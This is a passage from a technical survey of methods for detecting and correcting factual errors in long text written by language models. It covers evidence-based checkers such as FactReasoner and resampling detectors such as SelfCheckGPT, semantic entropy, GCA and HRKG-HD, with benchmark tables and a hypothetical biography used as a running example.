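| Checker | F1, Wikipedia | Score gap, Wikipedia | F1, Google | Score gap, Google |
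|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore prompt | 0.73 | 0.16 | 0.82 | 0.14 |
| FactVerify | 0.73 | 0.19 | 0.82 | 0.13 |
| VeriScore prompt | 0.64 | 0.27 | 0.81 | 0.13 |
| FactReasoner, each claim's own texts | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| FactReasoner, all texts | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.83 | 0.16 |
| FactReasoner, all texts and links between them | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.83 | 0.16 |

With Wikipedia, the full method is well ahead. Its advantage seems to come mainly from letting a text retrieved for one claim support another, rather than from the probabilistic reasoning. The first version reasons in the same way but doesn't share texts between claims, and it does no better than the FActScore prompt. The improvement comes with the second version, which adds this sharing. The links between texts add nothing measurable, which Marinescu and colleagues attribute to most of them being equivalences. A fairer test of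 the reasoning would also give the simple prompts all the texts, or at least the most relevant ones from the whole pool.

With Google results, the lead in F1 shrinks to 0.01, and the score gap becomes larger than that of the simple prompts. Marinescu and colleagues attribute this to noisier texts, which cause the relation model to predict support where there is none. The labels may also be partly responsible, because they record only whether Wikipedia supports a claim. If the checker approves a true claim that only a newspaper confirms, that counts as a mistake.

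The choice of source made a bigger difference on questions from AskHistorians, an online history forum. With Wikipedia alone, the second version left 10 of about 22 claims per answer undecided, at a posterior near 0.5. With Google, it left 3 undecided, and the estimated factual precision rose from 0.45 to 0.76. No one had labelled these claims, so the rise doesn't prove greater accuracy. The results do show how many "unsupported" claims only lacked evidence, and FactReasoner has the advantage of recording those separately.

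Marinescu and colleagues also propose an entropy score for the whole passage, the average of −*P* log *P* over its claims, and treat a value near zero as a sign of truth. But −*P* log *P* approaches zero when *P* approaches 0 as well as when it approaches 1, so a passage whose claims are all certainly false would get the same score as a perfect one. The individual posteriors are therefore safer to use.

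### Correcting the passage from the same graph

*FactCorrector* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026) uses FactReasoner's verdicts to rewrite the passage. It gives a language model the original passage, the claims FactReasoner judged false or undecided, and every text linked to a false claim. The model writes a new version and FactReasoner scores it. This repeats until the score reaches a target or stops rising.

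VELI5 is a set of long answers to questions from another online forum. Half of the answers were written by a model and contain deliberate errors. FactCorrector raised average factual precision on this set from 0.70 to 0.93 with Mixtral and from 0.78 to 0.97 with Llama 3.3. Its average gain over four models was 0.21, compared with 0.16 for RAC, which corrects each claim using that claim's own evidence. The comparison favours FactCorrector because FactReasoner, the checker inside its loop, also computed the final scores. FactCorrector gained almost nothing on the AskHistorians answers, which already scored about 0.89 or more.

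Results were less encouraging in a small human study of 30 corrected answers. FactCorrector fixed 67.4% of the false claims but preserved only 60.9% of the correct ones, and another 27.7% of the correct claims were lost. Answers averaged 2.3 false and 4.4 correct claims, so FactCorrector fixed about 1.6 errors and lost about 1.2 correct claims per answer. A lost claim has not necessarily become false, but an editor should compare the two versions before accepting the new one.

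The rewriting model sees the whole passage, so it could correct Voss's age when it corrects her birth year, but nothing in the graph makes it do so. If FactReasoner rejects the birth year and wrongly accepts the age, the model isn't told that the age is wrong, and the rewritten passage may contradict itself. A consistency check on the new version could catch this with little extra computation.

### Belief trees

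Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM Hallucination Detection via Belief Tree Propagation*, use a similar kind of inference, but replace retrieved texts with statements that a language model generates. These statements are logically related to the one being tested. The model may split the original statement into parts, write premises that support or contradict it, or propose corrected versions. Each new statement can have related statements of its own, forming a tree. In the experiments, the tree had at most two levels below the original statement.

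The model's confidence in each statement comes from the probability it gives to "True" rather than "False". Hou and colleagues treat this confidence as a noisy sign of whether the statement is true, and measured the noise on 120 labelled examples from WikiBio-GPT3. GPT-3.5 gave a confidence of at least 0.9 to 65% of true statements and 32% of false ones, so a confidence that high only about doubles the odds that a statement is true.

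In one of their examples, the model gives a confidence of 0.1 to the true statement that a star's temperature depends on its mass and energy. With even starting odds, that confidence alone implies a 0.29 probability that the statement is true. Suppose the tree adds a statement that follows from the first, with a confidence of 0.95, and one that contradicts it, with a confidence of 0.1. Both confidences are consistent with the original statement being true, so its probability rises to 0.43 under the published tables. Two related statements aren't enough to reverse the verdict here, which is why the method generates more.

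The results depend on the subject. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a random false statement a worse score than a random true one, so guessing scores 50%. With GPT-3.5, belief trees reached 79.4% on FactCheckGPT, a set with many scientific questions, against 76.0% for the model's plain confidence. On the biographies of WikiBio-GPT3, they scored 80.7%, below the 82.6% of SelfCheckGPT, which uses resampling. Reasoning about related statements probably helps less with a birth date than with a freezing point, because a birth date mostly doesn't follow from other facts.

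The main drawback for a passage with dependent sentences is that each sentence gets its own tree. A tree for Voss's birth year might include her age in 1962, but the method doesn't connect it to the sentence in the passage that gives that age. The model also generates the related statements from what it has learned, so if it has learned the wrong birth year, it can produce a tree of consistent falsehoods that a single reliable page would expose.

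### How joint checking goes wrong

Adding links helps only if they are labelled accurately. When Marinescu and colleagues replaced the large relation model with a small one trained to recognise entailment, the first version of FactReasoner had an F1 of 0.66 with Wikipedia evidence. Comparing every claim with every text lowered F1 to 0.53 and raised the average number of claims marked as contradicted from 5 to 16 per biography. Most pairs of claims and texts are unrelated, and each extra pair is another chance for a false contradiction.

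A biography in that test had 31 claims on average, each with up to three Wikipedia texts, so there could be 93 different texts and 2,883 pairs of a claim and a text. If the relation model wrongly reported a contradiction in 1% of these pairs, the graph would contain about 29 false contradictions, nearly one per claim. Links between texts, or between claims, would let each mistake affect more of the graph.

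A less obvious fault in the factor table is that each further claim a text entails makes the text itself look less credible. This happens because the two weights add up to 2*p* for a false text but only 1 for a true one. With *p* at 0.9, a claim has a posterior of 0.89 if it is the only one the text entails. If the same text entails ten claims and there is no other evidence, each gets 0.59. The verdicts stay the same, but a weak contradiction from elsewhere could overturn them. The effect is worst for a long biographical page that confirms much of the passage. Setting both weights for a false text to 0.5 would remove the effect and hardly change the worked example.

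Repeated sources have the opposite effect. Suppose three websites copied the wrong birth year for Voss from one old directory, and the relation model gives each an entailment probability of 0.8. One site would give the claim a posterior of about 0.80, but three raise it to 0.98, although they contain no more information than one. FactReasoner removes duplicate texts but not reworded copies. Labelling the copies as equivalent doesn't help, since it only makes the texts true or false together, and each one still adds its own factor in favour of the claim. The two-claim calculation has the same weakness. If two linked claims each have a probability of 0.7 based on the same page, combining them gives 0.84, though the evidence still justifies only 0.7. The best remedy is to trace the texts to their origin where possible and count each origin once.

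Checking claims together also takes more computation. Checking them separately takes about one verdict per claim. FactReasoner's second version needs one call for each pair of claim and text, and the third also needs one for each pair of texts, which could mean more than 8,000 further calls for the biography above. Deduplication lowers these numbers considerably when many claims lead to the same page, but doubling the length of a passage still roughly quadruples the number of pairs. The results so far don't justify the extra calls for pairs of texts. One way to make fewer calls would be to check every claim separately against the pooled evidence, and run the joint calculation only for claims that share a date, a person or an event with one that has already failed.

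## Detecting errors by asking the model again

When there is no outside evidence to check a passage against, a detector can compare it with other versions generated by the same model. If the model generates a biography of the same person twenty times, with some randomness in its choice of words, facts it learned well should appear in most versions, while fabricated details should change from one version to the next.

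*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) traces this to the probabilities behind each word. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model gives "footballer" a high probability. After "John Smith is a", many professions are about equally likely, so the model picks one almost at random. In new versions of the Voss biography, the birthplace might always be Graz while the birth year changes from 1931 to 1926 to 1934.

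If the model repeats a claim when asked again, that shows it has learned the claim, but the claim may still be false. The methods below differ mainly in what they ask the model to repeat: the whole passage, the answer to a question about one claim, the name of the subject, or the next sentence.

### SelfCheckGPT: comparing each sentence with new versions

SelfCheckGPT starts with the passage to be checked and has the model answer the same prompt *N* more times, with *N* = 20 in the original tests. It compares every sentence of the passage with every new version, then averages the results into a score for the sentence. In the variant that did best, a language model reads one version and answers whether it supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5. If *x*ᵢₙ is the result for sentence *i* and version *n*, the sentence's score is

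*S*(*i*) = (1/*N*) Σ *x*ᵢₙ

The passage's score is the average of its sentences' scores. If 6 of 20 versions support "Mara Voss was born in Graz in 1931" and 14 don't, that sentence scores 14/20, or 0.7. This score doesn't show whether the place or the year caused the disagreement.

Manakul and colleagues tested five ways of making the comparison on WikiBio-GPT3, a set of biographies written by GPT-3. The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve (AUC-PR) for finding false sentences. Random guessing would score 73.0, the percentage of sentences that are false. The last column shows the correlation between passage scores and human scores, where 100 is perfect.

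| Comparison with each new version | AUC-PR, false sentences | Correlation, passages |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore: similarity to the closest sentence | 82.0 | 58.2 |
| Multiple-choice questions: do both texts give the same answer? | 84.3 | 61.1 |
| Word counts: how rare is the sentence's rarest word across all versions? | 85.6 | 64.7 |
| Entailment model: does the version contradict the sentence? | 92.5 | 74.1 |
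| Prompt: does the version support the sentence? | 93.4 | 78.3 |

Counting words takes almost no compute, yet it beat two more elaborate methods, probably because an invented name or date is often the rarest word in its sentence. Nearly three quarters of the sentences were false, which made the top score of 93.4 easier to reach. On the harder task of finding seriously wrong sentences in passages that GPT-3 had not completely invented, the prompt variant scored 53.2, against 29.7 for guessing.

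When the researchers replaced the new versions with the opening paragraph of the subject's Wikipedia article, the score on the harder task rose to 65.3 and the passage correlation to 85.9. The labels were based on the same source, which favours this method, but a checker that has a reliable page should still use it. Increasing the number of new versions from four to twenty helped much less, raising the passage correlation from 76.5 to 78.3.

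SelfCheckGPT handles derived errors fairly well because each new version is a complete biography. A version that puts Voss's birth in 1926 will probably make her 36 in 1962, so both the false year and the false age will lack support. It handles dependence by reference less well because the prompt contains only one new version and one sentence from the passage. In "She studied chemistry at the university there", the word "there" is then read as a place in the new version. If that version has Voss born and educated in Vienna, it will seem to support the sentence, even though "there" originally meant Graz. Rewriting the sentence as a self-contained claim before the comparison removes this problem.

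### Semantic entropy: questioning each claim

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) look for what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, when a model is asked the same question several times about the target of the drug sotorasib, it sometimes names the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one.

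Entropy measures how widely a set of outcomes spreads. Semantic entropy applies it to meanings, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. Simply regenerating each sentence of a biography doesn't work well, because the new sentence may describe the person's family where the old one gave a profession. The difference then reflects the order of topics and not any doubt about the facts. Farquhar and colleagues therefore question the model about one claim at a time:

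1. A language model splits the passage into claims.
2. For each claim, it writes six questions that the claim could answer.
3. The original model answers each question three times, as briefly as possible, with the earlier part of the passage in the prompt.
4. A smaller model groups these answers and the original claim by meaning. Two answers go together if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other.
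5. The detector computes the entropy of the groups for each question and averages it over the six questions.

If *P*(*c*) is the share of answers in group *c*, the entropy is

SE = −Σ *P*(*c*) ln *P*(*c*)

Suppose that one question is "In what year was Mara Voss born?" The passage has 1931 and the new answers are 1931, 1928 and 1926. The groups contain two, one and one of the four answers, so

SE = −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.25 ln 0.25) = 1.04

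The score would range from 0 if all four answers match to 1.39 if all four differ. Only five values are possible with four answers, so a single question gives a coarse measure. Suppose three of the six questions about the birth year score 1.04, two score 0.56 (three answers agree and one differs), and a badly aimed one scores 0. The claim's final score is the average, 0.71. If more than half of the answers are refusals such as "unknown", the method treats the uncertainty as maximal.

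Farquhar and colleagues tested this on 150 claims, 45 of them wrong, from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little coverage elsewhere. Semantic entropy separated the wrong claims from the correct ones better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. It also did better overall than showing GPT-4 the alternative answers before asking, although that method did slightly better once the most suspicious 20% of claims were set aside. Most of the procedure's mistakes came from questions that didn't address the main point of the claim.

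Including the earlier part of the passage in step 3 keeps each question on topic, but it can also hide derived errors. If the prompt already gives 1931 as Voss's birth year and 1962 as the year she won the prize, the model will probably answer "31" every time it is asked how old she was when she won. The entropy is then near zero, although the age is wrong. This may be one reason Chakrabarti found lower semantic entropy for errors that directly follow another error. *IUQ* (2026) also asks the model short questions about each claim, but leaves out the passage, so the model has to recall the age without seeing the false birth year. Questions asked without the passage need full names and dates, because the model may otherwise answer about another Mara Voss.

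The procedure also requires many model calls. Each claim takes two calls to write the questions and 18 to answer them, so a passage with 25 claims needs 500 calls before any grouping.

### FactSelfCheck: one score per fact

FactSelfCheck keeps SelfCheckGPT's complete new versions but scores knowledge triples instead of sentences. A language model lists the people, places and relations in the passage and builds triples from them. It then uses the same lists to extract triples from the new versions, so that "won" in one text doesn't become "received" in another. The simplest score for a fact *f* is the share of versions that lack it:

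*H*(*f*) = 1 − (number of versions containing *f*) / (number of versions)

Exact matching misses paraphrases, so Sawczyn and colleagues also tried two variants in which a language model judges whether each version supports the fact. One variant compares the fact with the triples from each version, and the other compares it with the version's full text.

The detector can score a sentence by taking the mean or the maximum of its facts' scores. Suppose the birthplace in the first sentence of the Voss biography scores 0.05 and the birth year scores 0.80. The mean is 0.43 and the maximum is 0.80. With a threshold of 0.5, the sentence passes if the detector uses the mean, because the correct birthplace offsets the wrong year.

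The maximum did better than the mean on both of the researchers' test sets. On WikiBio-GPT3, the full-text variant had an AUC-PR of 92.5 with the maximum and 91.0 with the mean, while SelfCheckGPT reached 93.6. On FavaMultiSamples, a set of answers on more varied subjects, exact matching scored 48.5 with the maximum and 36.2 with the mean, while SelfCheckGPT scored 46.9 and random scoring got 21.7. Scoring single facts therefore doesn't reliably improve verdicts on sentences.

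FactSelfCheck's advantage is in locating the error. Sawczyn and colleagues had GPT-4o label 5,488 facts against Wikipedia biographies. FactSelfCheck scored 93.4 at finding the false ones, against 86.2 for a version of SelfCheckGPT that gave each fact the average score of its sentences. When GPT-4o tried to correct the generated biographies from memory, 23% of the sentences were factual without any hints, 25% with a list of suspect sentences and 31% with a list of suspect facts. The researchers chose the thresholds for those lists on the same data, so the gain may be smaller on other data. Even with the list of suspect facts, 64% of the sentences were still wrong, because identifying a false fact doesn't supply the correct one.

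### Reverse validation: recovering the subject

Yang and colleagues, who built the PHD set of short ChatGPT articles, turn the task around. The original prompt gave the model a name and asked for information. Reverse validation gives it the information and asks for the name:

1. The model rewrites the article without its subject's name, either as one question or as a numbered list of requirements.
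2. In a new session, the model names the subject that fits. With a list, it also estimates what percentage of the requirements that subject meets.
3. The detector accepts the article if the name matches the original exactly and, for a list, the percentage is above 90.

This method assumes that false details make a bad search query. For the Voss biography, the model would have to find a chemist born in Graz in 1931 who won the Lenk Prize for synthesising corvanol. If it invented some of these details when it wrote the biography, they may lead it to someone else or to nobody.

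Yang and colleagues scored the verdicts by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged articles that contain an error) with recall (the share of erroneous articles that the method flags).

| Method | F1 | Precision | Recall | Tokens per article | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always flag | 41.3 | 26.0 | 100 | – | – |
| Reverse validation, list of requirements | 59.1 | 48.0 | 76.9 | 510 | 7.3 |
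| Reverse validation, one question | 52.3 | 40.7 | 73.1 | 297 | 2.7 |
| SelfCheckGPT with BERTScore | 41.1 | 26.0 | 97.4 | 436 | 122.4 |
| LMvsLM (one model cross-examines another) | 25.5 | 75.0 | 15.4 | 5,975 | 29.5 |

The best variant caught about 60 of the 78 articles with errors but also flagged about 65 of the 222 clean ones. That is good enough to decide which articles need a proper check, as Yang and colleagues intended, but not to reject an article outright. When asked directly whether each article was factual, ChatGPT approved all 300, including the 78 with errors.

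The comparison is probably unfair to SelfCheckGPT. Yang and colleagues used its weakest variant and chose the threshold on 200 passages that all contained errors. On such a set, a detector does best by flagging everything, and SelfCheckGPT then flagged almost everything in PHD. Yang and colleagues instead attribute its result on PHD to the difference between the two sets.

Many of the false alarms came from differences in naming. For an article on Maximilian II Emanuel, ChatGPT answered "Max Emanuel, Elector of Bavaria", and for "History of Jordan" it answered "Jordan". Both answers named the right subject, but neither matched the title exactly. Replacing exact matching with a model's judgment raised precision but sharply lowered recall.

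Outdated facts cause the opposite mistake. One article said the National Hockey League had 31 teams, though another team had joined in 2021. ChatGPT had learned the old number, so it identified the league from the description and the article passed. Such errors help explain why reverse validation did worst on the most familiar subjects, where its F1 was 41.9.

This method uses all the claims in a passage together, but one false detail matters less as the passage grows. If the model judges perfectly, an article that misses one of nine requirements scores 89% and fails, while an article that misses one of eleven scores 91% and passes. A long biography of a famous person can contain several errors and still identify its subject easily, so the method suits short articles best.

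### Judging a sentence by what might follow it

*Enhancing Hallucination Detection via Future Context* relies on the tendency of false sentences to occur near one another. The detector reads the passage up to and including the sentence being checked and writes several possible next sentences. It adds each one to a prompt asking whether the original sentence is accurate, and averages the answers. The detector can be a different model from the one that wrote the passage.

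The clustering seen in GPT-3's biographies also appeared in these sampled continuations. In all six test sets, false sentences were followed by continuations that the detector judged false more often than true sentences were. The researchers treat this as a correlation, which is enough for detection. A continuation helps most when it and the sentence being tested are both true or both false. A false continuation of a true sentence can mislead the detector.

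The table shows AUROC, on which guessing scores 50, averaged over the six sets. Each method used four sampled next sentences.

| Detector model | Asking directly | SelfCheckGPT | Looking for contradictions between resampled sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.9 → 71.1 | 73.5 → 74.8 | 65.7 → 70.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 59.9 → 63.2 | 69.4 → 72.4 | 65.4 → 67.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 67.4 → 69.4 | 66.7 → 67.3 | 54.9 → 60.8 |

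Every average rose, but these figures are weak evidence about long passages. One of the datasets contains only isolated statements. In four others, a sentence counts as false if it contradicts a second sampled version, even though the second may be the wrong one. Only WikiBio-GPT3 has human labels for sentences in complete generated passages. There, the continuations raised SelfCheckGPT's score by 9.0 points with Gemma and 0.3 with Llama, but did not raise it with Qwen, which often produced useless continuations such as "Sure!" For verdicts on whole passages, scores for asking directly rose from 52–58 to 57–60, which is still close to guessing.

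Continuations use fewer tokens than complete answers. In one set, Llama's sampled next sentences averaged 43 tokens, while a complete alternative answer took 318. Some mixtures of fewer complete answers and more continuations matched or beat the accuracy of complete answers alone while using fewer tokens.

A finished passage already contains its real next sentences, and these worked better than sampled ones as the researchers included more of them. But the real sentences can still reinforce an error. For example, "At 31 she was its youngest winner" agrees with the false birth year in the Voss biography, so this sentence helps only if the detector has some other reason to doubt it.

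### Which choices work best

The February 2026 comparison by Bouchard and colleagues is the best guide to choosing among these designs. Five models answered 500 requests for biographies and 400 questions about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains, then generated ten new versions of each answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the claims and sentences by comparing them with Wikipedia. The table gives the range of AUROC across the five models for the best scorer of each kind.

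| What the detector compares | Biographies | Science and geography |
|---|---|---|
| Each claim with complete new versions | 72–79 | 67–72 |
| Answers to a question about each claim | 62–65 | 56–59 |
| Each sentence with complete new versions | 65–72 | 57–67 |
| Each sentence with the closest sentence in each version | 62–70 | 57–67 |
| Answers to questions about each sentence | 65–69 | 55–63 |

The simplest claim-based method is the best default. It uses a small entailment model to estimate the probability that each new version entails the claim, then averages these probabilities. Methods that arrange the claims and versions in a graph were never more than one percentage point better, and they have to split every new version into claims. For every model on both sets, the best claim-based scorer beat the best sentence-based one, but claims and sentences had separate labels, so this comparison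 is only approximate. Question-based methods, however, mostly worked better on sentences than on claims.

A claim's score also depends on how the detector treats versions that don't mention it. If one of five new versions has Voss moving to Oslo in 1970 and the other four leave the move out, a detector that looks for support gives the claim a confidence of about 0.2, while one that looks only for contradictions gives it about 1. Looking for support worked better for all five models on both sets. With Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, it scored 79, against 72 for looking only for contradictions. A missing detail is therefore a useful warning on average, though it can lower the confidence given to a true claim.

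Five new versions are usually enough. Going from one to three raised AUROC by 5 to 7 points, and going beyond five typically added less than 1 point. Checking a passage with 25 claims then takes six extra generations, five for the new versions and one to split the passage into claims, plus 125 quick entailment checks. The question-based method needed 176 generations for the same passage.

The poor results that Bouchard and colleagues got with questions do not directly refute Farquhar and colleagues, who used larger claims and wrote six questions for each instead of one. Small claims often lead to ambiguous questions, so larger claims are a better starting point for methods that use questions.

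Averaging the claim scores was also the best way to estimate a passage's factual precision. Using only the least certain claim's score lowered the correlation with the true precision by 0.10 to 0.17 on average. This is compatible with FactSelfCheck's use of the maximum, because one false fact makes a sentence false, whereas a passage's precision is an average over its claims.

The scores are more useful for ranking claims than as probabilities. When Bouchard and colleagues removed the less certain half of the claims from Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, the share of correct claims rose from 72% to about 90%, though this also removed some true claims. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, and the science questions covered only subjects with long Wikipedia articles, so the results may differ for newer models and obscure subjects.

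### What resampling cannot see

A model repeats an error it has learned just as it repeats a fact. If it wrongly gives Voss's birth year as 1931 nine times out of ten, the claim's hallucination score will be about 0.1, however many versions the detector collects. More samples give a better estimate of what the model tends to write, but they don't show whether it is true. Farquhar and colleagues exclude learned errors from the scope of their method.

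*DECK* (2026) sorts hallucinations by the model's consistency and confidence, and calls claims that repeat a common misconception "entrenched". A biography may contain an entrenched claim next to invented dates, and resampling is likely to find only the dates. *DECK*'s experiments used short answers with one claim each, so how often entrenched errors occur in biographies remains open. *IUQ* gives reason for concern about longer text, because its sampled biographies could be very similar even when they were based on false information, and models invented facts that kept an answer logically consistent.

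True claims can also be missing from the new versions. A short biography has room for only some of a person's life, so the move to Oslo may appear in only one of five versions because it is unimportant rather than doubtful. A detector should record "absent" separately from "contradicted". It could first compare every claim with complete versions, then ask direct questions only about the absent ones. If the model answers "Where did Mara Voss move in 1970?" with "Oslo" every time, it probably left the move out of the other versions because it was unimportant. Combining the two methods this way would take far less computation than questioning every claim, though none of these studies tested it.

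A detector that compares claims one at a time misses link errors, which are false connections between claims. "Mara Voss won the Lenk Prize in 1962" and "Mara Voss synthesised corvanol" may both appear in every version, even if each version gives a different reason for the prize. If the claim about the prize includes the reason, the detector can find that variation. It will still miss the error if the model makes the same false connection every time, as it might by saying that Einstein won the Nobel Prize for relativity.

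Scoring claims one at a time also discards evidence about which errors belong together. Suppose that five new versions give Voss's birth year and her age at the prize as follows:

| Version | Birth year | Age in 1962 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1931 | 31 |
| 2 | 1928 | 34 |
| 3 | 1931 | 31 |
| 4 | 1926 | 36 |
| 5 | 1928 | 34 |

The claims "born in 1931" and "aged 31 in 1962" each appear in two of the five versions, so each scores 0.6. They appear in the same two versions, and the age changes whenever the year does, which suggests that one claim depends on the other. The scores don't show this, because two unrelated claims that each appeared in two versions would also score 0.6.

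## Comparing linked facts as graphs

Two detectors try to use the links between claims by arranging the facts from each version of the text in a graph, so that the facts around a claim affect its score. They are GCA ("graph-based context-aware"), by Fang and colleagues, and HRKG-HD, by Li and colleagues, which is named after the "hyper-relational knowledge graphs" it builds. Both rely on resampling and use no outside evidence.

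The motivating example for GCA is the sentence "Einstein won the Nobel Prize for proposing the theory of relativity." Einstein did win the prize and did propose relativity, but he won for his services to theoretical physics, especially his law of the photoelectric effect, according to the official citation on Nobel Prize's *Albert Einstein* page. A detector that checks (Einstein, received, Nobel Prize) and (Einstein, proposed, theory of relativity) separately misses the error because each fact is true on its own.

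Both detectors beat most of the other methods in their own published comparisons. But GCA's results on short articles come mainly from asking questions about each triple, and neither design reliably catches the kind of error in the Einstein sentence.

### How GCA compares two versions

GCA works in six steps:

1. GPT-4 extracts knowledge triples from the passage and from ten new versions by ChatGPT, then checks the triples against the text and corrects them.
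2. GCA builds a graph for each version. The people, places and things are nodes, and the relations are the edges between them.
3. Sentence-BERT, a small language model, turns the name of each node into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for names with similar meanings.
4. A graph network mixes each node's vector with those of its neighbours.
5. GCA matches the passage's triples with those of each new version and computes a consistency score.
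6. Three further tasks ask the model about each part of a triple.

The mixing in step 4 is called message passing. If *e*ᵥ is the vector of node *v*, its new vector is

*e*ᵥ′ = σ(*W*₀*e*ᵥ + Σᵣ Σᵤ *W*ᵣ*e*ᵤ / *c*ᵥᵣ)

The inner sum covers the neighbours *u* that relation *r* joins to *v*, and *c*ᵥᵣ is a scaling constant, typically the number of those neighbours. *W*ᵣ is a table of weights for the relation, *W*₀ is another for the node itself, and σ is a simple function that acts on each number in the result. After one round, the vector for "Nobel Prize" contains some information about Einstein. After two rounds, it also contains some information about relativity, passed on through Einstein's vector.

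In step 5, two triples match if they have the same subject and similar enough relations. If their objects' mixed vectors are also similar enough, the passage's triple gains a point. It loses a point if a triple that doesn't match it has a similar object, because the new version may be giving a different relation between the same two things.

The penalty can also count against true claims. Voss was born in Graz and studied there. If the extractor records "Graz" as the object of both triples, the claim about her birthplace gains a point and then loses it when a new version contains both facts. Fang and colleagues recognise that two relations between the same two things can both be true, but found such cases rare (1.9% in their two main test sets).

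### The questions do most of the work

A true fact may be missing from the new versions, so step 6 checks each triple in three other ways:

- **Subject:** the model writes a question whose answer should be the triple's subject, then answers it several times.
- **Relation:** GCA hides the relation and has the model fill it in several times.
- **Object:** the model invents five alternatives to the object and then picks out the true triples from all six.

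Each task produces a score between 0 and 1, the share of the model's answers that agree with the original triple. GCA adds these to the consistency score *C*, with a weight for each:

*F* = *w*₁*S*(subject) + *w*₂*S*(relation) + *w*₃*S*(object) + *w*₄*C*

The subject question includes other triples from the passage that have passed an initial consistency check. These clues narrow down the possible answers, but they can also give the answer away. For example, if the question asks which chemist was born in 1931, won the Lenk Prize and moved to Oslo in 1970, the model may answer "Mara Voss" from the prize and the move alone, even though the birth year is wrong.

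GCA scored an F1 of 55.4 on PHD, the set of 300 short ChatGPT articles, with an accuracy of 68.3%. Fang and colleagues then removed parts of the method to see what each contributed:

| Version of GCA | PHD, F1 | PHD, accuracy | WikiBio-GPT3, F1 | WikiBio-GPT3, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 55.4 | 68.3% | 90.7 | 83.2% |
| No graph comparison | 54.0 | 67.7% | 87.1 | 78.2% |
| Comparison without the graph network | 52.8 | 66.7% | 83.7 | 73.1% |
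| No questions about the triples | 38.1 | 40.3% | 90.7 | 83.2% |
| No question about the subject | 36.4 | 54.6% | 84.5 | 73.9% |

On PHD, the whole graph comparison improved accuracy by 0.6 points, or about 2 articles out of 300. Without the questions, F1 fell to 38.1, below the 41.3 that a detector would get by flagging every article. Removing only the subject question lowered F1 slightly more than removing all three tasks, which is hard to explain unless the other two tasks add noise when used without the subject question.

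The graph looks more useful on WikiBio-GPT3, where it added 3.6 points of F1 and the questions added none. But PHD is the better guide to what each part contributes, because nearly all WikiBio-GPT3 passages contain errors, so almost any change that makes a detector flag more of them will improve its score.

The comparison with other methods is also less favourable to GCA than it looks. The strongest rival in the published table is the single-question variant of reverse validation, with an F1 of 52.3 on PHD. Yang and colleagues got 59.1 with the variant that lists requirements, and their precision and recall imply an accuracy of about 72%. This much simpler method therefore did better than GCA on both F1 and accuracy.

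Fang and colleagues report that GCA's lead over reverse validation is statistically significant, with *p* = 0.049 for F1 and 0.0073 for accuracy. A paired test on just three differences, one for each test set, gives these values. The third set is a subset of the second, so there are only two independent comparisons.

The most direct evidence on linked errors comes from TripleCom, a set of passages chosen because they contain false connections. GCA scored an F1 of 92.7 on it and reverse validation scored 81.1, but the scores imply that TripleCom has no error-free passages, so flagging everything would score 100. In a separate example, a ChatGPT article on Honoré IV of Monaco attributed his French to his father's adoption of the language, when the real reason was that he was born in Paris. GCA flagged the sentence, while semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT missed it. The error is a false connection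 between facts, but the example doesn't show whether the graph or the questions caught it.

### HRKG-HD keeps the details of a fact

Like TriQua, HRKG-HD attaches qualifiers to its triples, so it can store the fact that Voss won the Lenk Prize together with the year and the reason. *Message Passing for Hyper-Relational Knowledge Graphs* (Galkin, Trivedi and colleagues, 2020) also uses Einstein to show why such details matter. He attended two universities, and plain triples can't easily show whether he received the same degree from both.

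GCA's graph represents each fact as an edge, so a fact can't have qualifiers such as a date or place. HRKG-HD makes each fact a node and connects it to its subject, its object and the value of each qualifier. Facts about different people are then linked if they share a date or place. Each fact node's initial vector encodes the full text of the fact, including its qualifiers.

HRKG-HD also uses message passing, but with attention, which gives some neighbours more weight than others. For a node *v* and its neighbour *u*, the weight is

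αᵥᵤ = exp(*s*ᵥᵤ) / Σₖ exp(*s*ᵥₖ)

where *k* runs over all the neighbours of *v*. The score *s*ᵥᵤ depends on the two nodes' vectors and on the type of edge between them, such as "has subject" or "reason". The weights add up to 1, and the node's new vector is

*h*ᵥ′ = σ(Σᵤ αᵥᵤ*W*ᵣ*h*ᵤ)

HRKG-HD then looks for a matching fact in the new versions. The two facts must have the same subject, similar relations and at least one type of qualifier in common. For a match, the consistency score is

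*C* = *S*(*o*, *o*′) + (1/*m*) Σ *S*(*q*ₖ, *q*ₖ′)

Here *S* is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. The first term compares the objects and the second averages over the *m* qualifiers that both facts have, so a perfect match scores 2.

A fact without a match goes to reverse verification, which uses the questions borrowed from GCA. This includes every fact with no qualifiers, because a match requires a shared qualifier. A simple fact, such as a birthplace, may therefore skip the graph comparison.

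HRKG-HD flags a sentence if its facts score below a threshold, and flags a passage if it flags any sentence in it. One wrongly flagged sentence is therefore enough to flag an accurate passage, and a longer passage has more sentences that could be wrongly flagged.

### Results by length of dependency

Li and colleagues compared HRKG-HD with seven other methods. On LHD, their set of long articles with densely linked facts, HRKG-HD had an F1 of 66.1 for passages and 72.4 for sentences, compared with 60.8 and 66.2 for GCA. HRKG-HD also had the highest passage score on every other set except HaluQuestQA, where it scored 95.8 and a method designed for long answers to questions scored 96.2.

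They then grouped the results by the distance in the graph between the false fact and the facts bearing on it. The table gives F1 scores, including those for kernel language entropy, a method related to semantic entropy and the strongest that doesn't use a graph of facts.

| Dependency | HRKG-HD | GCA | Kernel language entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long (3 or more facts) | 77.5 | 67.2 | 55.8 |
| Short (1 or 2 facts) | 67.1 | 65.8 | 65.8 |
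| None | 62.0 | 62.0 | 62.0 |

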